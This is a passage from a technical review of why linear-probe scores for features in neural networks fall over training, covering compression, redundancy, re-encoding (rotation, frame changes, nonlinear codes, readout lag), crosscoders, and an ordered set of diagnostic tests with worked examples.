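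In both strategies, attention heads in the second layer find the right label in the sequence and copy it to the output. The strategies differ in the first layer. During the copying phase, some first-layer heads attend from each label to the image just before it, which lets the second layer find the label that followed a matching image. Later, these heads attend from each label to itself, and the researchers believe that they turn the label into a typical picture of its class.

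Two experiments support this account. When the researchers replaced the second layer of every checkpoint with the one from the end of training, copying rose and fell as it had originally, except in the earliest part of training. When they instead fixed the first layer at its version from one checkpoint, the network's behaviour stopped changing from that point on.

The change in the first layer should also make a feature fade. While copying is the main strategy, the vector at each label should carry information about the image before it. Once the heads attend to the label itself, the network no longer writes that information there. A probe for the previous image at the label's position would probably be accurate early in training and inaccurate later, even though the task had not changed. Singh and colleagues did not fit such a probe, but doing so would directly test redundancy in a sequence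 model.

The shared second layer also helps to explain why copying appears at all. On data that only copying could solve, a new network made little progress for a long time, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had finished learning the hybrid strategy. However, the hybrid can develop without copying. When the researchers stopped the first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, copying never appeared, and the hybrid developed at almost the same speed.

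They summarise the interaction in a small mathematical model with the loss

L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) · ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖².

The vectors a, b and c represent the parts of the copying strategy, and d, b and c represent the parts of the hybrid. The starred vectors are the correct values. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so a strategy works only when all three of its parts are right. Both strategies share b and c, just as they share the second layer of the network. The last term penalises having a and d at the same time, because the first-layer heads cannot serve both strategies fully.

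If μ is positive, the loss can reach zero only when d is correct and a is zero. But the model learns a faster, because a has 20 entries and d has 160. In simulations, copying forms first and then disappears as the model learns d. The competition term pushes a back to zero; weights in this model do not decay just because they are unused.

If μ is zero, either strategy can bring the loss to zero, and the network ends up using the faster one. Singh and colleagues therefore made the matching image in the sequence identical to the query image, which made copying easier and removed its disadvantage. Copying then persisted in the small network, and it showed no sign of decline during the run in the 12-layer networks of the 2023 study.

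### A shifting trade-off between loss and complexity

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, offer a more general explanation, based on a task with a hidden variable. Each sequence contains up to 16 pairs of an input x, which is a list of eight numbers, and an output

y = t · x + noise.

The vector t stays the same within a sequence and the network has to infer it from the pairs, so t is a world-state feature in the sense used here. However, the paper compares the networks' predictions with two ideal methods and does not probe for t.

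The training data uses M different vectors t, chosen at the start. One ideal method, ridge regression, estimates t from the pairs without using this set, so it also works for new vectors. The other memorises the M vectors and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the pairs better. The memorising method has the lower loss on the training data, but its advantage shrinks as M grows.

For M between 16 and 128, the two-layer transformers first approached ridge regression and then moved to the memorising method. Their error on new vectors fell and then rose. For M of 362 or more, they stayed with ridge regression until the end of training.

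To explain this, Carroll and colleagues borrow a result from Bayesian statistics. Suppose that the simple solution has a loss higher by D, and that the accurate solution is more complex by C. The measure of complexity, called the local learning coefficient, is a kind of effective count of parameters. With n data points, Bayesian inference prefers the simple solution as long as

log(n) / n > D / C,

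if we ignore smaller terms. The left side shrinks as n grows, so the preference eventually switches to the accurate solution.

For example, if D is 0.01 and C is 50, the switch comes at about 54,500 data points. If D is 0.005, it comes at about 117,000. A smaller advantage in loss therefore takes more data to overcome the extra complexity, which fits the finding that the networks with many vectors had not switched by the end of training.

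To check the explanation, the researchers estimated the complexity of their finished networks. The memorising networks' complexity rose with M and exceeded that of ridge regression at about the values of M where ridge regression began to appear temporarily. Above M = 32, the estimate unexpectedly levelled off, possibly because the networks only partly carried out the memorising method.

Networks learn by gradient descent, not by Bayesian inference, so the formula is only an analogy for training over time. It also predicts that every network eventually leaves ridge regression, but those trained with the largest M never did. Carroll and colleagues leave the reason open. The analogy suggests that, late in training, a more complex and accurate record of the world state might replace a simple, approximate one. A probe for the simple record would then show the feature fading while the loss was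 still improving.

### An attribute that later learning cancels

A feature's contribution to the output can also rise and fall without a change of strategy. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) shows how a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear steps learns to predict the properties of an item it is given, such as whether a canary can fly.

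The theory splits the relation between items and properties into patterns called modes, each with a strength s. In one of their examples, a strong mode separates animals from plants, and a weaker one separates birds from fish. If the weights start out small and the inputs are uncorrelated, the strength of a mode within the network at time t is

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀),

where a₀ is its starting value and τ sets the time scale. Each mode grows slowly, then quickly, and levels off at s. Stronger modes grow earlier, so the network learns that a canary is an animal before it learns that a canary is a bird. In between, it treats canaries and salmon alike and predicts that a canary can swim to some extent. The bird–fish mode then subtracts this prediction. The authors compare such errors with the false beliefs that young children hold for a time.

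In an invented example, two modes with strengths 3 and 1 both start at 0.001, and τ is 1. The first mode adds 0.2 times its current strength to the attribute, and the second subtracts 0.6 times its own.

| Time | First mode | Second mode | Attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
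| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

The attribute peaks at about time 2 and returns to zero because 0.2 × 3 equals 0.6 × 1. Its correct value is always zero, and the network's error drives the second mode to cancel the first. Here the gradient removes the attribute, whereas a redundant feature fades after its gradient has vanished.

The rise and fall appears only in the output, and nothing fades in the hidden layer. Saxe and colleagues show that a mode's contribution to an item's hidden activity is proportional to √a(t), and a(t) only increases in this example. A probe refit at time 6 to separate the items by either mode would do at least as well as one fit at time 2.

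If AlphaZero did drift away from Stockfish's valuation of material, one possible explanation is that later training corrected an early estimate. But the theory covers only linear networks that start from small weights.

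## Re-encoding: when the feature stays but its code changes

When a network re-encodes a feature, a probe's score can fall even though the feature is as strong as before and the network still uses it. The direction that carries the feature may rotate. The network may describe the feature relative to something different, such as by recording Othello discs as mine or yours instead of black or white. It may encode the feature as a nonlinear function of the activations. Or the readout may change, so that the network's answers become wrong while its last hidden state stays as informative as before.

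### Rotated directions

Later layers read the residual stream by multiplying it by a matrix W. Suppose that training rotated every vector z in the stream to Rz and changed each W to WR⁻¹. The later layers would then receive WR⁻¹Rz = Wz, exactly as before. The loss would not change either, so nothing in it holds the coordinates in place. (This freedom is only approximate in networks that rescale each coordinate by its own learned factor.)

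A small example shows what rotation does to a frozen probe. A network stores two unrelated features, c and d, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, in two activations. A probe fitted at step 10,000 reads c from the first one. If later training rotates the pair by an angle θ, the first activation becomes c cos θ + d sin θ, and the frozen probe scores

r² = 1 − [(1 − cos θ)² + sin² θ] = 2 cos θ − 1.

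| Rotation | Frozen probe, r² | Refit probe, r² |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.73 | 1 |
| 60° | 0 | 1 |
| 90° | −1 | 1 |

A negative score means that the probe does worse than one that always predicts the average. At 90° the frozen probe outputs d, which varies as widely as c but is unrelated to it. The refit probe scores as well as before the rotation, unless it has a penalty on its weights and the rotation spreads the feature over many activations.

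Dingeto measured this kind of drift in the small transformers trained on made-up stories. Probes fitted at one checkpoint fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, with all three random seeds. To find out whether the information was still there, Dingeto fitted an affine map

z_old ≈ A z_new + b,

which converts new activations into the old coordinates. Fitting it took about 7,000 pairs of activations for the same inputs and no labels. After the conversion, the old probes worked as well as they had originally in all nine cases. Apparently only three of these nine compare two checkpoints of one run, and the other six compare networks trained from different random starts.

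Dingeto then tried simpler maps on three cases, one of them from a single run. The best rotation recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Maps of rank 1 or 4, which can change only one or four dimensions, recovered almost nothing. In these 256-dimensional networks, nearly full recovery took a change of rank 16 to 64 that also stretched or sheared the space, so the code had changed by more than a rotation. Dingeto also cites Duan, who reported the same drift and the same kind of repair in models with 2 and 7 billion parameters.

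If an affine map can undo the drift, applying that map and then the old linear probe amounts to applying a single linear probe to the new activations. Such drift therefore leaves the score of an unpenalised refit probe unchanged, so it can't explain falling scores in a grid of such probes. The loss of content under reconstruction training in the same study was different, because refit probes failed too.

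### How far directions turn in language models

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, measured the drift in Pythia-70m by training a sparse autoencoder on the activations of layer 3 at step 3,000 and applying it unchanged at step 143,000, the end of training. McCann scored the autoencoder by explained variance, which works like r² for the whole activation vector.

| Activations given to the step-3,000 autoencoder | Explained variance |
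|---|---|
| Step 3,000 | 0.907 |
| Step 143,000 | −0.86 |
| Step 143,000, after a fitted rotation | 0.73 |

The rotation is the solution to the orthogonal Procrustes problem. The matrices Z₁ and Z₂ hold the centred activations from the two checkpoints, one input per row, in the same order. The rotation R that minimises ‖Z₂R − Z₁‖ is UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of Z₂ᵀZ₁.

McCann also reports how far R is from leaving everything in place, as the distance ‖R − I‖ = 16.81. A random rotation in 512 dimensions gives about 32, which is what McCann found between networks trained from different random starts. The distance translates into an average turn. If θᵢ are the angles of the rotation in d dimensions, then

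‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 Σ cos θᵢ,

so the average cosine is 1 − 16.81²/1,024, or 0.72. If every direction had turned by the same amount, that would be about 44°.

The recovery to 0.73 doesn't prove that individual features survived. In a separate two-layer transformer that tracks nested brackets, the autoencoder reconstructed random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations almost as well as the activations themselves, with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. So a rotation could restore the score just by aligning the overall shape of the two sets of activations. Between different Pythia-70m networks, the average correlation between a feature's activity in one network and in the other was only 0.25 to 0.44 after rotation, depending on the layer. McCann doesn't report this correlation for two checkpoints of one run.

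Drift also seems to slow down. In the bracket network, an autoencoder from step 30,000 still explained 90 to 95% of the variance at step 58,000 without rotation, and at least 98% with it. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied drift in far more networks, training 45 new Pythia models with between 14 million and 410 million parameters. During training, they fitted new probes for seven linguistic tasks, such as identifying parts of speech.

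Each probe has one weight vector per answer, and these vectors span a subspace. The researchers measured the angle between the subspaces at consecutive checkpoints, where 0° means the probes read the same directions and 90° means they read unrelated ones. The angle rose until about step 1,000, stayed level until about step 10,000, and then fell to around 20° by the end of training. The pattern was similar across all five model sizes.

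Even rotations of 20° per interval can add up. If a direction rotated by 20° in each interval, independently of the last, the cosine between the first direction and the eleventh would be about 0.94¹⁰, or 0.54. The r² of a frozen probe would drop from 1 to 0.07 over those ten intervals, though the direction would look fairly stable across any single interval.

The angles don't predict refit scores. van der Wal and colleagues found that large early turns coincided with rising scores, while in the smallest model, small late turns sometimes coincided with falling scores. The angles also reflect both rotation and migration, because each probe reads a learned weighted average of all layers. If the best layer changes, the average changes, and the probe's subspace can turn even if no layer's code has changed.

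### Changing neurons behind a stable behaviour

Individual neurons in a feed-forward network are different because each applies its own nonlinear step, so a network can't rotate them into one another without changing what it computes. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) nevertheless found that the neurons behind a stable behaviour keep changing.

Wilam studied OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for program code, at 35 checkpoints covering two trillion tokens of training. The features were 169 elements of Python, such as the keyword that starts a loop or the function that returns a length. For each one, Wilam chose the 5% of neurons (7,373 of 147,456) that responded most strongly to it relative to the same word outside its role, such as in a comment. Measuring the same network twice with different prompts gave sets of neurons that overlapped by about 84%, so turnover of about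 16% counts as noise.

Python's grammar sometimes dictates the next token, and for 16 of these elements Wilam could measure the loss at such places. It had settled after the first 84 billion tokens, 4% of the run: of 24 measurements, 20 were flat from then on and 4 rose. The network came to depend on the current neurons more over time. Removing them raised the loss by 0.06 nats more than removing a random set of the same size at the first checkpoint, 0.25 nats more at 84 billion tokens and 0.40 nats more at the end. (A nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits.)

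The set of neurons never stabilized for any of the 169 elements. Over intervals of 20,000 to 30,000 steps, turnover beyond the noise fell from 40% after 84 billion tokens to 30% late in training. Only 14% of the neurons chosen at 84 billion tokens remained in the set at the end, and by then removing the old set did not clearly do more damage than removing a random one. Yet linear probes identified the Python elements with a median accuracy of at least 0.998 at all three trained checkpoints where Wilam fitted them.

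Of the neurons that left a set, 57% came back at a later checkpoint, compared with 17% of matched neurons that were also outside the set. Wilam reads this as a large pool of neurons that can all carry the feature, from which training keeps drawing a different sample. In the same study, the response to 148 of the 169 elements shrank during training while the loss stayed flat, so shrinking and re-encoding can happen together.

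If you tracked a fixed list of neurons from an early checkpoint, these features would therefore look lost, but a refit probe would hardly be affected. The evidence comes from one training run and from artificial prompts, and Wilam can't say what drives the turnover. Free random movement of the weights doesn't explain it well, because turnover kept slowing even though the learning rate was constant.

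### Mine and yours, black and white

Rotation moves a feature to new directions but leaves its values alone. A change of reference frame alters the values. In Othello, let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour, 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

k = t · m.

If both players move equally often and t is unrelated to m, the colour has no correlation with either t or m, so the best weighted sum of the two predicts it with an r² of 0. The colour is the product of t and m, which a linear probe can't compute from the two separately. Two linear probes, one fitted to positions where black is about to move and the other to positions where white is, would read the colour perfectly, because t is constant within each group.

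This explains why Hazineh and colleagues' black-or-white probes stopped near 75% accuracy. About 53% of the squares were empty. A probe that always detects empty squares but picks disc colours at random would be right on those 53% and on half of the remaining 47%, or 76.5%. The probes seem to have detected which squares had discs but little about their colours.

These probes were all run on a finished network, so they show that it uses the mine-or-yours frame but not that it ever used another. If the network switched frames during training, the black-or-white score would fall while the mine-or-yours score rose, and a researcher who tracked only the black-or-white score would report that the feature had faded. The published *MetaOthello* checkpoints would allow researchers to compare the two scores during training, but they would not show a switch within the first epoch.

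The closest evidence of a change of frame during training comes from Wilam's work on the code model OpenCoder, and concerns grammar rather than a board. OpenCoder uses different tokens for the same Python keyword depending on whether the line is indented. For the loop keyword, the overlap between the neurons that responded to each version rose from 44% of the maximum that measurement noise allows early in training to 59% by the end. The overlap rose for all twelve keywords Wilam could compare. The neurons' responses evidently came to depend less on the token and more on its role, but the change was gradual and still incomplete after two trillion tokens.

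If Othello networks switched from a black-or-white encoding to a mine-or-yours encoding in the same gradual way, both would be partly readable for a while. The black-or-white score would fall while the mine-or-yours score rose, instead of one replacing the other at a single checkpoint.

### Nonlinear codes

In a nonlinear code, the activations determine the feature but no weighted sum of them gives its value. McCann's bracket-tracking network, which had to report the nesting depth at every position, contains an example. One attention head in its first layer averages over the symbols so far, counting 1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one. Depth is this average multiplied by the number of symbols, so an average of 0.2 means a depth of 2 after ten symbols and 4 after twenty.

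A linear probe that reads the average and the position can't do that multiplication. The next feed-forward network does it approximately and produces a separate signal for each depth from 0 to 8, which a linear probe can read easily. How easily a linear probe can read the feature therefore depends on where in the layer the probe sits. If training moved the multiplication to a later layer, the probe's score at the earlier layer would fall without any loss of information.

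The form of the question matters as well. Networks that learn to add numbers modulo 113, meaning that they keep only the remainder after division by 113, can use a method built from waves, as Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 for this type of task. Suppose that the activations place the number n on a circle at the angle 2πkn/113, where k is a whole number that sets the wave's frequency. A probe that predicts n as a continuous value from the two coordinates of the circle scores approximately

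r² = 6 / (π²k²),

which is 0.61 for k = 1 and 0.02 for k = 5. A linear classifier with 113 outputs reads the same two coordinates and gets every number right, because the output for each candidate can be the cosine of the angle between it and the true number. So a network that changed from storing n on a line to storing it on a circle would lower the continuous probe's r² from 1 to 0.61 or less and leave the classifier perfect.

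The calculations show that nonlinear re-encoding can look like fading, but there is little evidence that it happens late in ordinary training. Most of the studies that tracked a falling score over training used linear probes. Hackett and colleagues used a much more flexible probe for depth in the robot model, and its scores still fell at every layer. A purely nonlinear code is therefore a less likely explanation for their result than for AlphaZero's.

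### A readout that lags behind

A probe reads the hidden state directly, while the network's answers pass through the readout. Its score for an output token is ℓ = h · w, where h is the last hidden state and w is the readout's row of weights for that token. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

Δℓ = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw.

An answer can get worse because the hidden state changed, the readout changed, or both. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes in Pythia models by combining the hidden states from one checkpoint with the readout from another.

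One study tested whether a model prefers "are" to "is" after a plural subject, such as "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet". In Pythia-6.9B, a linear probe could tell almost perfectly by step 512 whether the subject was singular or plural. At that step, the model's own readout was still at chance, as was the best readout borrowed from another intermediate checkpoint. The feature was easy to read long before the model's output reflected it.

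In Pythia-1B at step 1,000, the model's own readout got 80% of such choices right, and the final checkpoint's readout got 92.5% from the same hidden states. But when He and colleagues first rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%. This is probably because the rotation minimised the average difference over all 50,304 rows of the readout, while this task depends on a few of them. So if rotating the readout fails to recover a specific feature, that is poor evidence that the network has lost it.

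One experiment tested whether the delay comes from the readout's learning speed by training 31-million-parameter models with different readout learning rates. The gap between a probe and the model's own output, measured on how common the next token is, closed by step 1,024 at the normal rate and at four times that rate, but only by step 2,048 at a quarter of it. The models' final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. In the Pythia models, the mismatch occurred mostly early in training. After that, each hidden state worked best with the readout from its own checkpoint or a neighbouring one.

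### Failures after grokking

The readout can also break late in training. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and, much later, starts to answer new ones correctly. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi, 2026) studies one-layer transformers that grokked addition modulo 113 and then suddenly failed.

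They captured the training update at which five such networks failed, and compared the old and new readouts on the hidden states from just after the update. The table gives accuracy on unseen sums.

| Network | Old readout | Old readout plus a shared offset | New readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.39% | 32.11% | 31.87% |
| 1 | 94.18% | 9.42% | 9.09% |
| 2 | 100.00% | 0.93% | 0.93% |
| 3 | 91.01% | 53.34% | 53.60% |
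| 4 | 98.66% | 66.07% | 66.33% |

The shared offset comes from splitting the effect of the change in the readout, ΔW, into two terms:

ΔW h = ΔW (h − μ) + ΔW μ,

where μ is the average hidden state over the training examples. The second term is the same for every input. It raises the scores of some answers and lowers those of others, whatever the question. In these networks, the length of the average hidden state had grown to more than 10,000, so even a small change in the readout produced a large offset. The table shows that this offset alone accounts for almost all of the damage.

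New linear decoders, fitted only to training examples, recovered the sum with 98.20% to 100% accuracy at failed checkpoints of all five networks. The same kind of decoder stayed below 1.2% at initialisation and during memorisation, so the decoders weren't computing the sums themselves. A researcher who judged these networks by their answers would conclude that they had lost the sum, even though a refit probe could recover almost all of it.

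Janati and colleagues trace the failures partly to rounding errors. When the training loss is close to zero, the standard 32-bit calculation of the loss gives slightly wrong gradients. With a more accurate calculation from step 6,000 onward, none of the five networks failed in this way by step 100,000. This cause is unusual and tied to a tiny network with almost zero loss, so it provides little evidence about how often a readout breaks in larger models.

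Four other networks, which rescaled each vector to a standard length and used the accurate calculation throughout, didn't follow this pattern. All four failed between steps 14,271 and 15,789, but the damaging update was to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input symbols. Decoders fitted just before the failure reached at least 98.15%, while those fitted just after it reached between 2.65% and 93.82%. The hidden state itself became harder to read, but linear decoders can't show whether the missing information was lost or still present in a nonlinear form.

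### Following one feature with a crosscoder

Separate sparse autoencoders give no reliable way to match their features from one checkpoint to the next. A crosscoder avoids this problem by fitting a single sparse dictionary to several checkpoints at once. He and colleagues use a version that works as follows. Let x⁽ᵗ⁾ be the vector that represents one item at checkpoint t. The crosscoder first combines all the checkpoints into one shared code,

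u = Σₜ (x⁽ᵗ⁾ E⁽ᵗ⁾ + b⁽ᵗ⁾),

where E⁽ᵗ⁾ and b⁽ᵗ⁾ are learned weights and constants. Feature f then has the strength

a_f⁽ᵗ⁾ = u_f if u_f ‖D_f⁽ᵗ⁾‖ > θ_f, and 0 otherwise,

where θ_f is a learned threshold. The reconstruction at checkpoint t is

x̂⁽ᵗ⁾ = Σ_f a_f⁽ᵗ⁾ D_f⁽ᵗ⁾ + b_D⁽ᵗ⁾.

The crosscoder learns to make each reconstruction accurate using few features. Feature f has one code u_f for each item but a separate vector D_f⁽ᵗ⁾, its decoder direction, at every checkpoint. The vector's length, called the decoder norm, shows how strongly the feature contributes at that checkpoint, and its direction shows where in the activations the feature lies. The invented cases below compare two checkpoints.

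| Change between checkpoints | Norm, early | Norm, late | Cosine between directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little change | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| The feature rotates | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| The feature vanishes or shrinks | 1.0 | 0.02 | Not informative |

A frozen probe would fail for both the rotated and the vanished feature. The crosscoder's decoder norms distinguish them, because the rotated feature's norm stays high. Doubling a feature's codes and halving its decoder vectors leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so norms can't be compared between features, and only the shape of each feature's own norm curve is meaningful. A low norm also doesn't show whether the network has discarded a feature or only made it smaller.

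A change of reference frame can also make crosscoder results misleading. The feature "this square is black" is active on different boards from "this square is mine". Each crosscoder feature has one code shared by all checkpoints, so if a network switched from one frame to the other, the crosscoder would need two features, one whose norm falls and one whose norm rises. One feature would seem to die and another to be born, although the network still represented the board.

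*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge and colleagues, 2026) fitted crosscoders to activations from language models during training, using 800 million tokens of text, and described separate phases of feature development. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2026) also fitted crosscoders during training, using 400 million tokens, and found linguistic features that emerged, persisted or disappeared. Wilam describes its main result as consolidation, in which features and their effects on the output become established over training. This fits the turnover of neurons in the code model, because a feature can settle while the neurons that carry it keep changing.

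He and colleagues found that the share of fading features can depend heavily on which checkpoints the crosscoder is fitted to. They applied their crosscoder to the readout's weights, so x⁽ᵗ⁾ was the row for one output token. With 32 checkpoints of Pythia-1B, including the random starting point, about 24% of the features peaked early and then decayed. When they fitted a dictionary only to checkpoints from step 256 onwards, the share was 0.02%.

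The checkpoints heavily sample the start of training, with nine of the 32 coming from the first 128 steps, less than 0.1% of the run. The researchers also rescaled every checkpoint to the same overall size before fitting, so that large weights late in training wouldn't dominate. This also makes the random weights at the start count as much as trained ones. The dictionary probably uses many features to reconstruct those random weights, and these features decay as training overwrites the starting values. He and colleagues raise the possibility that the early features instead reflect a real stage in which the model predicts tokens mainly from how common they are.

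The shares also changed with the dictionary's size and sparsity and differed between models. Nearly all features persisted in Pythia-6.9B, while most emerged late in OLMo-2-7B, whose earliest checkpoint in the study was step 150. These results concern the readout's weights, but a crosscoder trained on activations also fits its checkpoints jointly. Early-decaying features in such a dictionary are weak evidence of fading unless they still appear when the first few hundred steps are left out of the fit.

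## Tests that tell the explanations apart

Compression, redundancy and re-encoding can all produce the same falling curve, but they predict different results when a researcher changes the probe or intervenes on the network.

The table compares a late checkpoint, after the score has fallen, with the checkpoint where it peaked. A probe's score is "high" if it is about as good as it was at the peak, and "low" otherwise. The tests use the layer where the curve fell, except for the joined probe, which receives the activations of every layer as one long vector. The refit linear probe has the same penalty as the probes that produced the original curve, and the other probes have no penalty. Ablation removes the feature while the network runs. Steering pushes the activations along the feature's direction to see whether the output changes to match.

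| Explanation | Refit linear probe | Frozen probe, realigned | Nonlinear probe | Unpenalised linear probe | All layers joined | Ablation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression: shrinkage | Low | High | High | High | High | Hurts | Works with smaller pushes |
| Compression: loss | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | No effect | Little effect |
| Redundancy | High until the feature erodes | Same | Same | Same | Same | Hurts early, not late | Works early, not late |
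| Re-encoding: rotation | High | High | High | High | High | Hurts | Works along the new direction |
| Re-encoding: nonlinear code | Low | Low | High | Low | Low | Unreliable | Erratic |
| Re-encoding: another layer | Low | Low | Low | Low | High | Hurts at the new layer | Works at the new layer |

**Shrinkage.** If a feature has shrunk, removing the penalty restores the score, unless other activity has covered the feature. In that case, shrinkage and loss look the same in every probe column. If the network still relies on the shrunken feature, later layers must amplify it. For example, if the feature's amplitude falls from 1 to 0.1 while its effect on the output stays the same, the later weights have grown tenfold, so a push of fixed length moves the output ten times as far.

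If the network has lost the feature, every probe fails and an ablation has nothing to remove. A push may still have some effect if the weights that used to read the feature survive. A network can also use a feature in early layers and then discard it. The late layer then matches the loss row, but ablating the feature at the earlier layer still hurts performance.

Testing the redundancy explanation requires ablating and steering the feature at several checkpoints to find when the output stopped depending on it. A probe can't show this because it may still detect the feature long afterward.

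Dingeto realigned a frozen probe with an affine map, which can undo a rotation, a stretch or a change of scale, but not a nonlinear change.

**Nonlinear code.** A nonlinear probe may calculate the feature from other information, so it helps to run the same probe on a checkpoint from before the feature first appeared. Steering is erratic because the effect of a push depends on a second variable. In Othello, for example, a push towards "mine" is a push towards black on one turn and towards white on the next.

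If the feature moved to another layer, the joined probe can still read it. The probe can also subtract what the last layers added to the residual stream, so it should recover a feature that their outputs have obscured. With eight layers of 512 activations, it has 4,096 weights per output and needs more examples than a single-layer probe, so its later scores should be compared with its own score at the peak. It can't find a feature that moved to another token in the sequence, which requires a separate probe at that token.

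### Checking that an ablation removed the feature

The ablation column applies only if the ablation removes the feature, which the usual method often fails to do. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small sequence models to track simple states, such as the parity of a bit string or the depth of nested brackets. Removing the single direction that a probe had found left the feature readable. In one bracket-tracking transformer, a newly fitted probe scored 1.000 both before and after the removal. In 58 of 60 measurements, the score after removal was within 0.02 of the score before.

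Suppose a network stores a yes/no feature y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, y), from which a new probe reads y perfectly. The network's accuracy collapses if later layers use the first copy and doesn't change if they use the second, so neither result shows whether the network needs y.

Jiang instead used iterative nullspace projection, which removes one probe direction after another until no linear probe beats chance. Removing all of those directions reduced the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 0.71 and 0.89, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by less than 0.03. One model that tracked parity lost only 0.02% of its accuracy when Jiang removed a single direction, but almost all of it when Jiang removed the whole subspace. The first test alone would have made that feature look redundant. Similarly,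 removing bracket depth had little effect in Sharma and colleagues' networks, but this is evidence that the networks don't use depth only if a new probe can't read it after the removal.

The table lists ablation as unreliable for a nonlinear code because the method removes only what linear probes can find. Jiang also found that a probe read the state best several blocks above the layer where deleting it did the most damage. So a shift in the best probe layer doesn't show that the network now uses the feature at a different depth.

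The probe and the ablation also need to act on the same vector. In Pythia's model family, the last vector in the standard list of hidden states has already been through a final normalisation. A researcher who mistakes it for the last layer's residual stream may report a late-layer change that comes from the normalisation.

### An order for the tests, and a worked case

The cheapest tests come first, because they can remove the need for the others:

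1. Repeat the curve with the same inputs, more training runs and the controls described below.
2. If the curve came from a frozen probe, refit or realign it.
3. Lower the penalty on the probe, down to zero if there are enough examples.
4. Join all the layers, and probe other tokens.
5. Fit a nonlinear probe.
6. Ablate and steer at every checkpoint, starting before the fall.

The last step has to begin early, before every probe fails, because a researcher needs a working probe to find the directions to ablate.

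In an invented example, a network reads chess games as lists of moves and predicts the next one. A sparse probe at layer 5 shows that one feature, whether the player to move still has a queen, fades during training. The fading curve, measured on fixed positions, looks the same in five training runs, and probes trained on shuffled labels score close to zero. Probe scores in the table are accuracy above chance, from 0 to 1. The ablation rows show the fall, in percentage points, in the share of top predictions that are legal moves.

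| Test | Step 20,000 | Step 50,000 | Step 100,000 | Step 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse linear probe | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Unpenalised linear probe | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| All layers joined | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Nonlinear probe | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Ablating the whole subspace | 18 | 2 | 1 | – |
| Ablating a random subspace | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cutting attention to the queen's capture | 2 | 17 | 19 | 19 |
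| Steering: predictions changed | 64% | 9% | 6% | – |

The penalty isn't responsible, because the unpenalised probe's score falls too. The joined probe rules out a move to another layer, and the nonlinear probe makes a nonlinear code unlikely. Between steps 20,000 and 50,000, every probe stays within 0.02 of its first score, while the effect of ablating the feature almost disappears. The output therefore largely stops depending on the feature before the feature fades. Over the same period, the network starts to rely on attention to the move that captured the queen.

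The best explanation is redundancy followed by loss at this position in the sequence, though the probes can't rule out that the feature only shrank below the level of other activity. If ablation had kept hurting performance until step 200,000 while the probes failed, the better conclusion would have been that the network had moved the feature into a form that none of the probes could read.

### Random-label tasks

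A probe can score well by learning the task itself from cues unrelated to the feature. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random label and trained a second probe to predict it. These labels have no connection to grammar, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the first probe's accuracy on the real task minus the second probe's accuracy on the random one.

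"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model with two recurrent layers. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate and a probe with one hidden layer was 97.3% accurate. On random labels they scored 71.2% and 92.8%. Selectivity, the difference between accuracy on real and random labels, was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the nonlinear one. The nonlinear probe could have reached its part-of-speech score largely by memorising.

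The same problem can make a feature seem to fade when it hasn't. If training makes word identity harder to read at one layer, a probe that partly relied on each word's usual part of speech will lose accuracy, even though the network represents grammar as well as before. ELMo's two layers differ in this way. The linear probe's accuracy was 0.6 points lower on the second layer, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher.

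A board probe can use different shortcuts, such as guessing from the length of the game that a square is occupied. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a control that shuffles the true labels among states at the same position in the sequence. After shuffling, position predicts the labels as well as before, but information specific to a state no longer does. In the two models tested, probes for the true labels beat probes for the shuffled labels by an average of 0.284 and 0.263 in area under the ROC curve.

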